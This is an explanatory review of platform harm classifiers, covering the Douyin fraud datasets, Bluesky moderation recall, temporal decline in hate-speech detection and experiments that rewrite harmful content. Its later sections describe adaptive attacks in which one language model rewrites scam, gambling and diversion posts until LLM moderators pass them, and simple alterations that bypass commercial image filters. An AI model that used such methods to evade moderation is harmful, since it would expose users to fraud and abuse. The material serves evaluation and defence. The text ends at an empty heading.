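# Harm classifiers and repackaged content: causal and counterfactual methods and the evidence for them

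## Harm classifiers, repackaging and distribution shift

A harm classifier is a model that estimates the probability that a piece of content, an account or a session breaks a platform's rules. Social networks and live-streaming services use these models to find fraud, hate speech and other forbidden material because they carry far more posts and streams than people could check. Many people who post such material respond to enforcement by repackaging it, which means changing the story, wording or format while keeping the aim. A classifier trained on the old version may then give the new one a low score. The resulting loss of accuracy, and whether methods borrowed from causal inference can prevent it, depend on how platforms get their training data and on what repackaging changes in the content.

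### From reviewed examples to a decision

Training starts from a set of examples with labels. The label *y* is 1 if the platform's record says that the example broke the rules and 0 if it does not. The model turns each example into a score *ŷ* between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average of this quantity small:

loss = −[*y* log *ŷ* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *ŷ*)]

For a harmful example, only the first term counts. A score of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05 and a score of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3, so confident mistakes dominate the total loss. The formula does not include the reason an example is harmful, so any feature that helps separate the 1s from the 0s lowers the loss, even if it is unrelated to the harm.

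*Live or Lie* (Qiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier of this kind for Douyin, a large Chinese live-streaming platform. Its input is the host's transcribed speech and on-screen text, and the viewers' comments, gifts and likes, from the first 30 minutes of a session. The larger of its two training sets held 176,347 sessions with about 709 actions each. Each label covers a whole session, and no reviewer marked which actions revealed a scam.

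A platform turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold and acting on whatever reaches it. Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels, sends images to a commercial service that returns scores for about a hundred visual categories, and fixed rules then convert some of those scores into labels. In the version Bluesky published in 2024, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the self-harm label. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, looked at 36 harmful image posts that both Bluesky and their own copy of its pipeline had missed. For 22 of them, a relevant score lay between 0.55 and the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught some of these but also flagged more harmless posts. Academic work tends to use a much lower threshold. For example, *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) counts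 a post as harmful if it scores above 0.5 on Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, and calls that a common choice.

Some flags lead automatically to a label or removal, while others send the item to a person for review. *Real Time Threats* (Gorwa and Thakur, 2024), a study of child safety on live-streaming services, found from interviews and company documents that firms use text classifiers to flag suspicious streams for human review and predictive scores to decide which user reports to read first. Human review is much slower. On Bluesky, the median explicit image is labeled within seconds, while the median threat waits 10.8 days.

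### One scam in several packagings

In one kind of live-stream scam, the host tries to move viewers to an outside site or chat, where accomplices will take their money. *Outsmarting the Chameleon* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives three stories the host can use to do this: a lottery giveaway, a job offer and an investment tip. The *intent* is the aim that stays the same across the versions, here moving viewers off the platform, and the *packaging* is the surface presentation that changes.

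*Live or Lie* describes a job-offer version of the scam. The host advertises at-home handicraft work and tells viewers to ask a "shopping assistant" about it. Planted viewers send virtual gifts and post that they earned money. Those who follow the instructions later pay for training and materials, and the scammers disappear. In a gambling version, the host shows live football scores and never mentions betting, while a few accounts in the chat tell curious viewers to check the host's profile or the pinned message. The theft happens outside the session, which therefore contains only indirect evidence of it.

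Packaging is a poor guide to intent. Real employers also recruit on live streams, and real shops also hold prize draws. The same story can also serve different aims. Qiao, Liu and colleagues list fraudulent sales on the platform as a separate objective from moving viewers off it, but in their case study, sessions that offer luxury goods at absurdly low prices also turn out to be redirection scams. Analysts have to infer intent from the session because no field in the data records it.

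### What changes when the data change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. An in-distribution (ID) test uses data like the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data that differ in time, source or style. Shifts have different causes, and for repackaging the important question is whether the relationship between intent and label stays the same.

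Language and topics change even when nobody is trying to exploit a classifier's weaknesses. Slang goes out of date, lottery scams offer a newer phone as the prize, and a football tournament fills the chat with team names. Sending viewers to a scam site is still forbidden, so the relation between what a message does and how it should be labelled stays the same.

Moving a classifier to another platform changes the format, the users and often the rules. The link holds only to the extent that both platforms forbid the same aims and their reviewers enforce the rules in the same way. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted the words in four moderation policies: 3,014 for Bluesky, 9,412 for X, 10,643 for TikTok and 26,298 for Meta. Length is a poor measure of substance, but policies that differ this much in detail are unlikely to forbid exactly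 the same content.

A rule change can reverse the correct label for content even when the content and the intent behind it stay the same. Suppose a platform lets hosts send viewers to outside shops on Monday, then bans all outside links on Tuesday. A shop could run the same stream on both days, word for word and with the same honest aim, but only Tuesday's would break the rules. Even a classifier that identified intent perfectly would mislabel Tuesday's stream until someone supplied new labels.

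In tactical shift, adversaries change the packaging on purpose to avoid detection. The link between intent and label survives, as it does under passive drift, but the problem is harder for two reasons. Scammers keep the versions that get through, so the new packaging concentrates where the classifier's scores are low. They also choose a story that serves their aim. The job offer gives viewers a reason to contact the "assistant", so a method that discards the story as surface detail may also discard part of the evidence. Qiao, Liu and colleagues make this connection between story and aim central to their account of live-stream fraud.

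It is reasonable to assume that the aim stays fixed for scams, but a fraudster can also give up redirection and sell fake phones instead. The shifts also occur together. A test set collected four months after training may contain all of them except the change of platform, which makes measured losses harder to interpret.

### Counting the errors

In this invented example, reviewers have checked 1,100 sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier with a fixed threshold has flagged 180.

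| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 180 | 920 | 1,100 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, 80/180, or 0.44. *Recall* is the share of harmful sessions that the classifier flags, 80/100, or 0.80. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, 100/1,000, or 0.10. Accuracy is nearly useless here because this classifier is right on 89% of sessions, while one that never flagged anything would be right on 91%.

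*F1* combines precision and recall in a single number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.57 for the harmful class and 0.94 for the harmless class. *Macro-averaged F1* is the unweighted mean of the two, 0.75. Some studies of hate speech and fraud report harmful-class F1 and others report macro-F1, so a 0.57 in one paper and a 0.75 in another can describe the same table of results.

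All of these figures are for one threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall at each threshold produces a curve, and the area under it is *PR-AUC*. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of harmful cases, 0.09 in the table. The older ROC-AUC is the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate. *Live or Lie* prefers PR-AUC because the many easily recognised harmless sessions can make ROC-AUC look too good.

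Two further measures hold the rate of one kind of error fixed and report the other. *Recall at a 10% false positive rate* is 0.80 in the example. The *false positive rate at 90% recall* is the share of harmless items flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 90% of the harmful ones. If catching 90 harmful sessions meant flagging 210 harmless ones, it would be 0.21. Both measures use a threshold chosen from the test data's labels. A platform has to set its threshold beforehand, and after a shift the old threshold may catch far less than 90% of harmful items.

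Precision, F1 and PR-AUC also depend on how rare harm is in the test set. The Douyin studies keep every harmful session and sample ten harmless ones for each. In a random sample of Bluesky posts, Singh and colleagues judged 2.7% harmful. A classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 would have a precision of 0.44 at the Douyin ratio and 0.18 at the Bluesky rate. Models can still be compared on the same test set, but their absolute scores do not carry over to live traffic.

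### Where labels come from

A platform cannot review everything, so most of its labels describe items that a viewer reported or an existing classifier flagged. Review also takes time. Bluesky's label for attacks on protected groups arrives after a median of 13 days. If a scammer changed stories every two weeks, a similar delay would mean that reviewers finished labeling a fake lottery at about the time a fake job offer replaced it.

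Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) defines it as the case where an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. Medical researchers have long called it verification bias, since only patients whom a doctor sends for the definitive test get a definitive diagnosis, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation among the affected fields. Which cases go unlabeled depends on the setting. In the fraud-detection setting of *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), nobody verifies the cases the model flags, but it eventually becomes clear whether those it lets through were fraud. Content platforms are closer to the reverse, because reviewers look at what the classifier flags, and the rest stays unexamined unless a user complains. Victims of an off-platform scam may lose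 their money days later and never report the stream.

Moderation can miss much of the harm on a platform. Recall cannot be estimated from flagged items alone, so Singh and colleagues drew 1,000 random Bluesky posts and judged them by hand. They found 27 harmful posts, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, a recall of 0.22. All 6 carried labels that Bluesky applies automatically. None of the 17 posts whose harm falls to human moderators, such as threats and abuse, had a label. With only 27 harmful posts, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.4. Majumdar and colleagues, an overlapping team, report a recall of 0.12 for Bluesky on 1,000 random posts, although their own flagging rates (0.6% labelled, 2.7% harmful, no false alarms) imply 0.22. On either figure, Bluesky missed most of the harm. Majumdar and colleagues also selected the 1,000 unlabelled posts most similar to ones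 that Bluesky had moderated, and judged 34.6% of them harmful. Because they searched where misses were likely, this rate describes the part of the "safe" pool nearest to known harm, not the platform as a whole.

When a platform treats the absence of a recorded violation as proof of safety, the harm its classifier misses enters the training data labeled as harmless. For example, a classifier trained on lottery scams gives low scores to the first job-offer scams. No reviewer opens them, few viewers complain, and the sessions join the pool from which engineers draw harmless examples. Because these sessions are labeled 0, for harmless, the next round of training lowers the scores of job-offer scams further. Retraining on fresh data, the usual remedy for drift, can therefore make the classifier worse at detecting the repackaged scam.

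The same error distorts evaluation. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) raises this concern for any model tested only on cases with observed labels. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 "harmless" sessions in the table above are job-offer scams that nobody reported, and that the classifier flagged none of them. Its true recall is 80 out of 140, or 0.57. A better model that flagged the same sessions plus all 40 scams would appear worse, with 40 more false positives and a false positive rate of 0.14. Reviewing a random sample avoids this problem, but at Bluesky's rate of harm, a thousand reviews yield only 27 harmful examples.

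### Intent without packaging

If every scam in a training set is a lottery, a model can reach a low loss by responding either to the push to leave the platform or to talk of prizes, because both fit the labels. Talk of prizes is then a *spurious cue*, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but may not do so later. Adding honest prize draws with the label 0 weakens the cue, and adding job-offer scams with the label 1 weakens it further. But the training set still lacks whatever story scammers use next. The push to leave also has no pure form that a model could learn instead, since it too reaches viewers in different forms, such as a remark about an assistant, a pinned message or a gesture at the corner of the screen.

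Causal methods try to supply information that the labels leave out. Invariance methods require a model's representation or prediction to stay the same across platforms, weeks or packagings. Counterfactual methods compare a session with a version that has the same intent but different packaging. Both need some way to tell intent from packaging, but every example in the data combines the two, so it is unclear whether a model can learn to respond to intent. High accuracy on an in-distribution test cannot answer this question, because a model that has learned to spot lotteries will score the same as one that has learned to spot redirection until the scammers change their story.

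## Measured decline on later data

The most direct way to measure how a harm classifier's performance changes over time is to train it on data from one period and test it on data from a later one. For live-stream fraud, the main evidence is a pair of Douyin datasets that Qiao and colleagues published with *Outsmarting the Chameleon*. Hate-speech studies cover longer periods, up to ten years, but deal mostly with ordinary changes in language and topic. Scores usually fall when the test data is far in time from the training data, but by widely varying amounts, and outdated training is only one cause.

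### Four months on Douyin

Qiao and colleagues named the two datasets May and June and divided each by date. All dates are in 2025.

| | May dataset | June dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 May–3 June, 176,347 sessions | 4–10 June, 79,552 sessions |
| Validation | 11–12 June, 23,562 | 15 June, 10,934 |
| ID test | 13–14 June, 22,462 | 16 June, 10,967 |
| OOD test | 23–24 September, 15,320 | 16–17 October, 16,722 |

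They cut each session to its first 30 minutes, because the aim is to catch scams early, and kept the actions of the 50 most active viewers. Every split has ten harmless sessions for each harmful one, so a change in the share of harmful sessions cannot explain a lower PR-AUC. The in-distribution tests also come from after the training period, by ten days in the May dataset and six in the June dataset. The comparison is therefore between test data from about a week after training and test data from about four months after.

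The study compares seven backbones, the models that turn a session's actions into a single vector for scoring. Three of them read the actions as one long sequence. The other four use multiple-instance learning, which breaks a session into pieces and learns from a label for the whole. The strongest is AC-MIL, which Qiao and colleagues introduced in *Live or Lie* to detect hosts who work with planted viewers. Each of its pieces holds one user's actions within a 100-second window, and the model compares pieces across users and times to find coordinated behaviour. These are the PR-AUC scores:

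| Backbone | May ID | September OOD | June ID | October OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.7189 | 0.6728 | 0.6801 | 0.6208 |
| Reformer | 0.7293 | 0.6570 | 0.6911 | 0.6189 |
| Informer | 0.7246 | 0.6586 | 0.6879 | 0.6028 |
| MIL-LET | 0.7241 | 0.6643 | 0.6942 | 0.6050 |
| TimeMIL | 0.7353 | 0.6443 | 0.6963 | 0.6316 |
| TAIL-MIL | 0.7316 | 0.6606 | 0.7029 | 0.6365 |
| AC-MIL | 0.7676 | 0.7045 | 0.7311 | 0.6858 |

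AC-MIL loses 8.2% of its PR-AUC on the May dataset and 6.2% on the June dataset. The extra work for reviewers is greater than those percentages suggest. To catch 90% of harmful sessions, the June model flags 13.5% of harmless ones in June and 21.3% in October. If there are ten harmless sessions for each harmful one, reviewers get 213 false alarms for every 90 harmful sessions caught, up from about 135.

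Every backbone's score falls, by 0.045 to 0.091. AC-MIL stays first, but the order of the others changes. TimeMIL falls from second on the May dataset's in-distribution test to last in September, while the plain Transformer rises from last to second. The weaker models start with similar scores, so some of this reordering may be noise.

Later harmful sessions might also be harder for any model to recognise. To compare a fixed model with an up-to-date one, Qiao and colleagues retrained AC-MIL on sessions from 8–14 October and ran it on the October test. Its PR-AUC was 0.7303, almost the same as the June model's score in June, so on this measure the loss comes from outdated training. But retraining barely improved the false positive rate at 90% recall, and the new model still flagged 20.2% of harmless sessions. Evidently, even a model trained days earlier had trouble telling some of October's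 harmful sessions from harmless ones. Hosts may have saved the pitch until after the first 30 minutes, or reviewers may have relied on evidence from outside the session. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Qiao and colleagues also report a decline in a production risk-detection model, with a plot that shows its PR-AUC falling from October to December 2025. They use the plot to motivate their method, which trains a model to separate intent from packaging. They do not give the production model's training dates or the share of harmful sessions behind each point. Because PR-AUC also depends on how rare harm is, the plot is good evidence that performance declined in production but weak evidence about the cause.

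### Hate speech over longer periods

Researchers were concerned about ageing hate-speech classifiers before the Douyin work. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier research on Italian tweets about immigrants, in which training on data from closer to the test month helped greatly, but a larger training set alone did not. Jin, Mu and colleagues split five datasets both at random and by date, with the same share of abusive posts in each split. The difference between the two scores is an estimate of how much worse a classifier performs on later posts.

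That gap is not always larger in datasets that cover a longer period. It was 16.9 F1 points on an English dataset covering 33 months, 9.7 on an Italian one covering 26 months, and only 0.7 on a Chinese dataset about sexism covering eight years. How researchers collected the posts seems to matter more. The English dataset came from searches that included an Australian cooking show, and most of the abusive tweets in its later part attack the show's contestants. On this dataset, a model already trained on other hate-speech data caught 84% of abusive tweets under the random split and 40% under the split by date. The Chinese dataset came from searches for general terms such as "feminism", so its topics changed less. When Jin and colleagues removed topic words from the English tweets, the gap for the pretrained model narrowed from 12.9 points to 9.7.

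They also tested OpenAssistant, a general language model, on the same English test sets without training it on the dataset. It scored 7.2 points higher on the late tweets than on the random sample, perhaps because more of the late tweets contained swear words. If the late tweets were inherently easier to classify, the measured gap understates how much outdated training data lowers scores.

In Persian, by contrast, the earlier tweets are harder to classify. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, labelled 1,000 tweets from each year from 2013 to 2022. A model trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 averages a macro-F1 of 87 on the last three years and 60 on the first three, an apparent loss of 27 points from testing on older data. But a second model, trained on tweets from all ten years, still falls by 16 points over the same range. About 60% of the apparent loss would therefore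 occur even with no time gap between the training and test data. The early tweets have a more varied vocabulary, and hateful tweets were less than half as common in 2013 as in the peak year.

In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) ask whether standard, static hate-speech benchmarks still show how well a model copes with changing language. In the first of two experiments, 20 language models labelled English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a Singapore dataset, as "respectful" or "toxic". The models received no training on older posts from the dataset, so the experiment tests performance across years, not a classifier fixed in 2017. F1 on hateful posts declined for most models, including GPT-4o, which had the best average score but fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on older meanings of words.

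Much of this decline has a simpler explanation. One model, FLAN-T5-small, never labelled a post hateful. If *p* is the share of harmless posts, such a model has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1 on the harmless class, which gives

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

A classifier that labels every post harmless had a harmless-class F1 of 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022, so the share of hateful posts must have dropped from about 50% to 29%. Combined with the published scores for GPT-4o, these shares imply that GPT-4o caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while its false positive rate rose from 31% to 36%. With both rates held at their 2017 values, the falling share of hateful posts would have lowered GPT-4o's hateful-class F1 from 0.76 to 0.63, about four-fifths of the actual decline.

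The second experiment controls for more by using 341 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they use a recently coined word or an older one with the same meaning. Season and class share therefore cannot explain a change in label within a pair. Six of the 20 models changed their label on more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so on 9.4%. Google's Perspective changed its label on 2.9% and had the highest macro-F1. A low rate doesn't always indicate a good classifier, since a model that gives every sentence the same label never changes its label.

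Old words also take on new meanings. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) narrowed more than 20,000 candidates to 19 English words, such as "snowflake", that gained a derogatory sense while keeping their ordinary one. A classifier will miss the insult if it recognizes only the ordinary sense, and will flag harmless uses if it always treats the word as a slur. HALTT is a word list and does not measure how much accuracy classifiers lose on such words.

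Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked the models on four standard benchmarks and on their own two experiments to compare fixed tests with changing ones. The rank correlations lie between −0.31 and 0.19, and every 90% interval includes zero. The researchers conclude that static benchmarks are unreliable predictors as hate speech evolves. The results do show that benchmark rank is a poor predictor of performance on the Reddit posts, since no interval for that experiment reaches above 0.24, but they don't show that time is the reason. The time-sensitive score is an average over years, so a model can lead the ranking while getting steadily worse, as GPT-4o does. The published yearly scores allow a more direct check. The models' rankings on the 2017 and 2022 posts have a correlation of about 0.9, so the best models hardly changed over five years. The mismatch with the benchmarks more likely reflects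 differences in the posts and in what annotators counted as hateful.

### From decline to repackaging

Qiao and colleagues call their September and October sets "tactical" out-of-distribution tests, but they chose the sessions by date. Each label records whether a session was malicious, but not whether the host used a lottery, a job offer or a new story. So the scores cannot show how many of the autumn scams used new packaging, or whether the classifiers missed those more often than familiar ones.

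The average number of users per session also rose over the same four months, from 37 in the June tests to 44 in the autumn ones. Scams alone cannot explain this rise. They make up one session in eleven, so their average audience would have had to grow by 77, and the data include no more than 50 viewers per session. Either ordinary streams or the sample of them must have changed too. The season may be one reason, since both training periods fall in the weeks before a major Chinese online shopping festival on 18 June, when honest hosts also push discounts and giveaways.

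Enforcement may also have changed. The datasets keep every session recorded as malicious, and their sizes imply roughly 1,000 such sessions a day in mid-June, 700 in late September and 760 in mid-October. Scammers may have become less active, or Douyin may have found a smaller share of them. If Douyin found a smaller share, more of the sessions labelled harmless in the autumn tests are actually scams, which makes the scores less reliable.

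Labelling standards can also drift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), which simulates human reviewers of changing quality, cites evidence that judgements of abusive language shift between labelling sessions. The October retraining cannot rule out such a shift on Douyin, because a model trained on October's labels learns both any new stories and any new labelling standard.

A label for the packaging of each harmful session would be the most useful addition. Analysts could then compare old and new stories within the same two days of October, when season, policy and the harmless sessions are the same for both. Suppose the June model caught 80% of lottery scams in June. If it caught 78% of them in October but only 50% of scams with a new story, the new packaging would be the likely cause. If it caught 65% of each, the cause would have to be something that affected both. Some new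 stories may be harder to detect at any time, so a model trained on examples of them would be a useful control.

Other checks would address the remaining explanations. The same reviewers could relabel a mixed sample of June and October sessions under one written policy without knowing the dates, which would expose a change in standards. A random sample of unflagged sessions would show whether Douyin missed more harm in autumn, and a test on sessions from the following June would help separate the effects of season and age. Scoring the June model on June's harmful sessions mixed with October's harmless ones, and then on the reverse, would also help and would need no new labels. If the model did badly on the first mixture and well on the second, the problem would lie mainly in the harmless sessions.

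Even a rise in new packaging would not prove that scammers were responding to the classifier. Job-offer scams could spread because more people are looking for work, or because these scams make more money. To show that scammers had changed tactics in response, analysts would need a dated record of Douyin's enforcement, so they could check whether new stories appeared soon after the platform began catching the old ones.

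## Experiments that rewrite harmful content and keep its meaning

Rewriting experiments can separate the effect of new packaging from everything else that changes over time, which tests on later data cannot do. Researchers take a harmful item, change its presentation, check that it is still harmful and run the classifier on both versions. Only the presentation differs, so any drop in the score must come from that change. However, a researcher or a language model chooses the change, and a scammer might choose a different one.

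In a *static* evaluation, researchers prepare the rewrites in advance and give every classifier the same set. Some sets are small, such as the 375 rephrased posts used to test CADET, a latent-factor method for detecting hate speech. In an *adaptive* evaluation, each rewrite depends on how the classifier responded to the previous one, much as a spammer edits a removed post and tries again.

### Twelve rounds of feedback

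Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built *EvoHarmBench*, an adaptive test, from 5,002 posts on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. The posts' writers had disguised the wording, and the posts had escaped moderation until users reported them. Each of five categories has about 1,000 posts: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and traffic diversion (steering users to an outside contact or site). Professional moderators recorded in plain language what each post meant. The researchers then sorted the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with similar aims and disguises.

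The test looks for one rewriting instruction that works on a whole cluster. In each round, a language model applies the current instruction to every post in the cluster. The moderator under test, which is also a language model, passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a reason. A scoring model compares the rewrite with the original and rates how recognisable the harm still is, from 0 to 1. Another model uses these results to propose a new instruction, which replaces the old one only if the cluster's score improves. If *b* is 1 for a rewrite that passes and 0 for one that the moderator blocks, and *c* is the recognisability rating, then

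cluster score = average of *b* × *c*

A rewrite counts toward the published success rates only if it passes moderation and *c* is at least 0.5. Without the second condition, the procedure could succeed by deleting the harmful content. For example, a casino advert rewritten as a weather report would pass moderation but would no longer advertise the casino.

Jian and colleagues tested thirteen moderators. For the seven large models, they also measured how many of the original posts each model missed without any rewriting:

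| Moderator | Original posts missed | Success rate after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Rewrites got past these models least often for abuse, with an average success rate of 62.5%, and most often for pornography, at 91.7%. The static and adaptive results differ most in some of the clusters about diversion and gambling. On one cluster of posts that divert users to other social media, the large models caught all of the originals, which a static test would use, but missed 94.2% of the final rewrites.

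The other six moderators were three small open models, each with and without extra training on moderation data. The rewrites' average success rate against them was 91.2%. The extra training used 5,000 real posts, half of them harmful, from the same five categories. It lowered the rewrites' success rate from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B, left it almost unchanged for Qwen3-8B (91.2% and 91.4%) and raised it from 90.6% to 92.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Most of Qwen3-4B's improvement was on pornography, and its results on spam and traffic diversion got slightly worse. Training on ordinary moderation data therefore gave little protection against new rewrites. The experiment did not test training on rewritten posts.

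The 42-point gap between the table's two columns reflects both feedback and the effect of a single rewrite by a language model, because the first column involves no rewriting. A plot of success by round gives better evidence about feedback because it starts with the first rewrite. Success rises quickly in the early rounds and then levels off. The procedure tunes each instruction on the same posts that it uses for the final score, so success rates may be lower on new posts.

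The rewrites also work, though less well, against moderators they were not tuned against. Jian and colleagues tested 1,000 final rewrites tuned against each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the other two models. Between 49% and 55% succeeded, compared with 72% to 77% against the model they were tuned against and 32% to 37% for the original posts. Part of the gain therefore comes from weaknesses the moderators share, and part is specific to one model.

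The choice of attacking model affects the success rate even more. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did all the rewriting, scoring and revising, partly because it refuses fewer such requests than the leading models. Its success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro was 73.0%. When Qwen3-32B replaced it, the rate was 39.9%, barely above the 37.1% of original posts that Gemini missed. With GPT-5.5, the rate was 12.3%, mainly because GPT-5.5 refused, wrote something harmless or returned a warning for 79% of the requests. The replacement models also did the scoring, so stricter scoring may explain some of the difference. Either way, an 80% success rate applies only to a particular pairing of attacker and moderator.

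### Whether the harm survives

Because the success rate depends on a model's rating of recognisability, the researchers compared the ratings with human judgements. They drew 520 final rewrites, half with a rating of at least 0.5 and half below, and kept the 438 that had passed moderation. Of the 272 that the scoring model rated as recognisably harmful, people agreed on 228, a precision of 83.8%. Of the 166 that it rated as unrecognisable, people found 128 harmful, so the model's recall was only 64.0%.

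Jian and colleagues conclude that their success rates are a lower bound on what people would recognise as harmful. The low recall supports this, but the precision does not, since reviewers judged about one in six counted successes not harmful. If the same error rates apply to the seven large models, the true average is between 67% and about 82%, depending on how many of the rewrites not counted as successes had passed moderation. The published 80.3% is near the top of that range. Even 67% is far above the 38.4% for the original posts, so the main finding holds.

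The test contains only harmful posts, so it does not measure false alarms, and a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect result. The prompt for traffic diversion told the models to let a post through when the evidence was insufficient, to avoid disturbing ordinary users. A stricter prompt would probably lower the success rate and block more honest posts, but these results don't show how many more.

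### Being understood and being missed

Altering harmful content to get it past a classifier may also make it harder for readers to understand. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure this trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. Algospeak is wording that people alter to get past automated moderation while keeping it clear to a broad audience. They wrote 20 short false claims about COVID-19, all of which GPT-4o recognised as misinformation. They then altered each claim using each of seven strategies, including abbreviations, emoji and code words, at five levels that changed from about 10% to about 50% of the words, which produced 700 altered sentences.

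Seven language models then did two tasks. For detection, they had to say whether a sentence contained misinformation. For comprehension, they had to restore the altered words, and a sentence counted as understood if the restored words were more than 95% similar to the originals. Fillies and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of results. For comprehension, it is

*U*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*a*(*d* − *m*)))

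Here *d* is the level of alteration, *a* sets how steeply comprehension falls, and *m* is the level at which half the sentences are still understandable. The detection curve, *D*(*d*), has the same shape with its own values of *a* and *m*. Someone who wants to reach as many people as possible would choose the level that maximises

*U*(*d*) × (1 − *D*(*d*))

Suppose that after a light alteration, 95% of readers understand a message and the classifier misses it 10% of the time. The product of these two rates is about 0.10. If a heavier alteration changes the rates to 70% and 70%, the product rises to 0.49. If the heaviest changes them to 10% and 95%, the product is about 0.10 again. The middle level is best for the evader here because detection falls sooner than comprehension. If comprehension fell first, no level would work well for the evader.

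Both rates tended to fall as the alteration increased. The decline was statistically significant for 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy in the detection task and for 33 in the comprehension task. With code words, comprehension fell before detection in all seven models. Comprehension dropped to half at a level between 0.5 and 1.2, depending on the model, and detection dropped to half between 1.7 and 3.7. The models were flagging sentences whose code words they could not decode. For some other combinations, detection fell first.

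The study's main limit is that it used language models instead of people in the comprehension task. The trade-off depends on the gap between what people understand and what the classifier detects, and people who share a community's slang could follow much heavier alteration than an outsider. In the human check by Jian and colleagues, reviewers still recognised the harm in 77% of the rewrites that had passed moderation but that the scoring model rated as unrecognisable. That study used other models and Chinese posts, but it suggests that as text is altered more heavily, a model's comprehension scores can fall well before people's do. If so, there is more room for evasion than the Stanford curves imply.

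The comprehension task is also stricter than ordinary reading, because a model must recover the original words even when a paraphrase makes their meaning clear. This may be why the estimated halfway point for paraphrases was below the lightest level of alteration in five of the seven models. Of the 49 estimated detection thresholds, 17 are at about 5.1, just past the heaviest level in the experiment, so the data do not show where detection falls to half in those cases. Many of them involve simple misspellings, which barely affected detection. The experiment used only 20 base sentences on a single well-known topic, and Fillies and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

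### Commercial image filters

A viewer can often still recognise an image after a crude change to its pixels. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) sent about 600,000 queries to three commercial image-moderation services, from OpenAI, Amazon and Google. They made seven simple changes to the images, none of which requires knowing how the services work. The success rate is the share of images that a service flagged as unsafe before the change and passed as safe after it.

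All three services could sometimes be bypassed, but at different rates. On a sample of pornographic images, one change reversed 6% of Google's decisions, 8% of OpenAI's and 44% of Amazon's. The same change reversed 35% of OpenAI's decisions on a second collection, which covers sexual, violent and self-harm images. In that collection, self-harm images were the most likely to get through and violent images were generally the least likely.

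Counting only images that the service first flagged separates the effect of the change from disagreements about what is unsafe, but it leaves out everything the service missed. OpenAI's service flagged only 11.5% of a set of memes built for research on hateful content, so the success rates for that set describe only the flagged memes. The measure also ignores images that the service rates safe at first and unsafe after the change. An image that barely reached the threshold may drop below it after almost any alteration, so some reversals may reflect borderline scores more than a weakness to a particular change. Comparisons between services also depend on thresholds, which the researchers had to set for Amazon and Google because those services do not return a simple safe-or-unsafe decision.

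### Rewriting the text but not the account

In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) asks whether a platform can find automated accounts from non-text information alone after their operators improve the writing. The data are 2,432 Twitter accounts from 2017 and 2018, of which 1,045 are bots. One classifier used 12 features of each account's self-description and a sample tweet. A second, which Katyal calls behavioural, used 24 features of the account, such as its age and follower count.

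Katyal then altered the bots' tweets in the test set so that surface features, such as the number of links, resembled those of human tweets. With every bot tweet altered, the text classifier's ROC-AUC (the chance that it scored a random bot higher than a random human account) fell from 0.842 to 0.785. The behavioural classifier's ROC-AUC stayed at 0.981.

Rewriting tweets could not have changed the behavioural classifier's score, because none of its 24 features depends on a tweet's text. Its score of 0.981 before any rewriting had already shown that account data were very informative in this collection. The experiment does not test how well the classifier would work against operators who respond to it. As Katyal acknowledges, they could buy old accounts with established followings. The verification badge was one of the most informative features, which 46% of the human accounts and 1% of the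 bots had, but the platform has since begun selling verification.

Katyal regards the fall to 0.785 as a lower bound on the damage, since a real language model would also change vocabulary and phrasing. For an upper bound, he replaced the bots' text features with values drawn from human accounts, and the text classifier's ROC-AUC fell to 0.466. With 416 human accounts and 314 bots in the test set, this is within sampling error of 0.5, although he describes it as well below chance. The procedure should produce a score near 0.5, because it removes the differences that the classifier relies on. Neither test used a language model, so the effect of real machine rewriting could lie anywhere between 0.466 and 0.785.

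### Simulated and real adversaries

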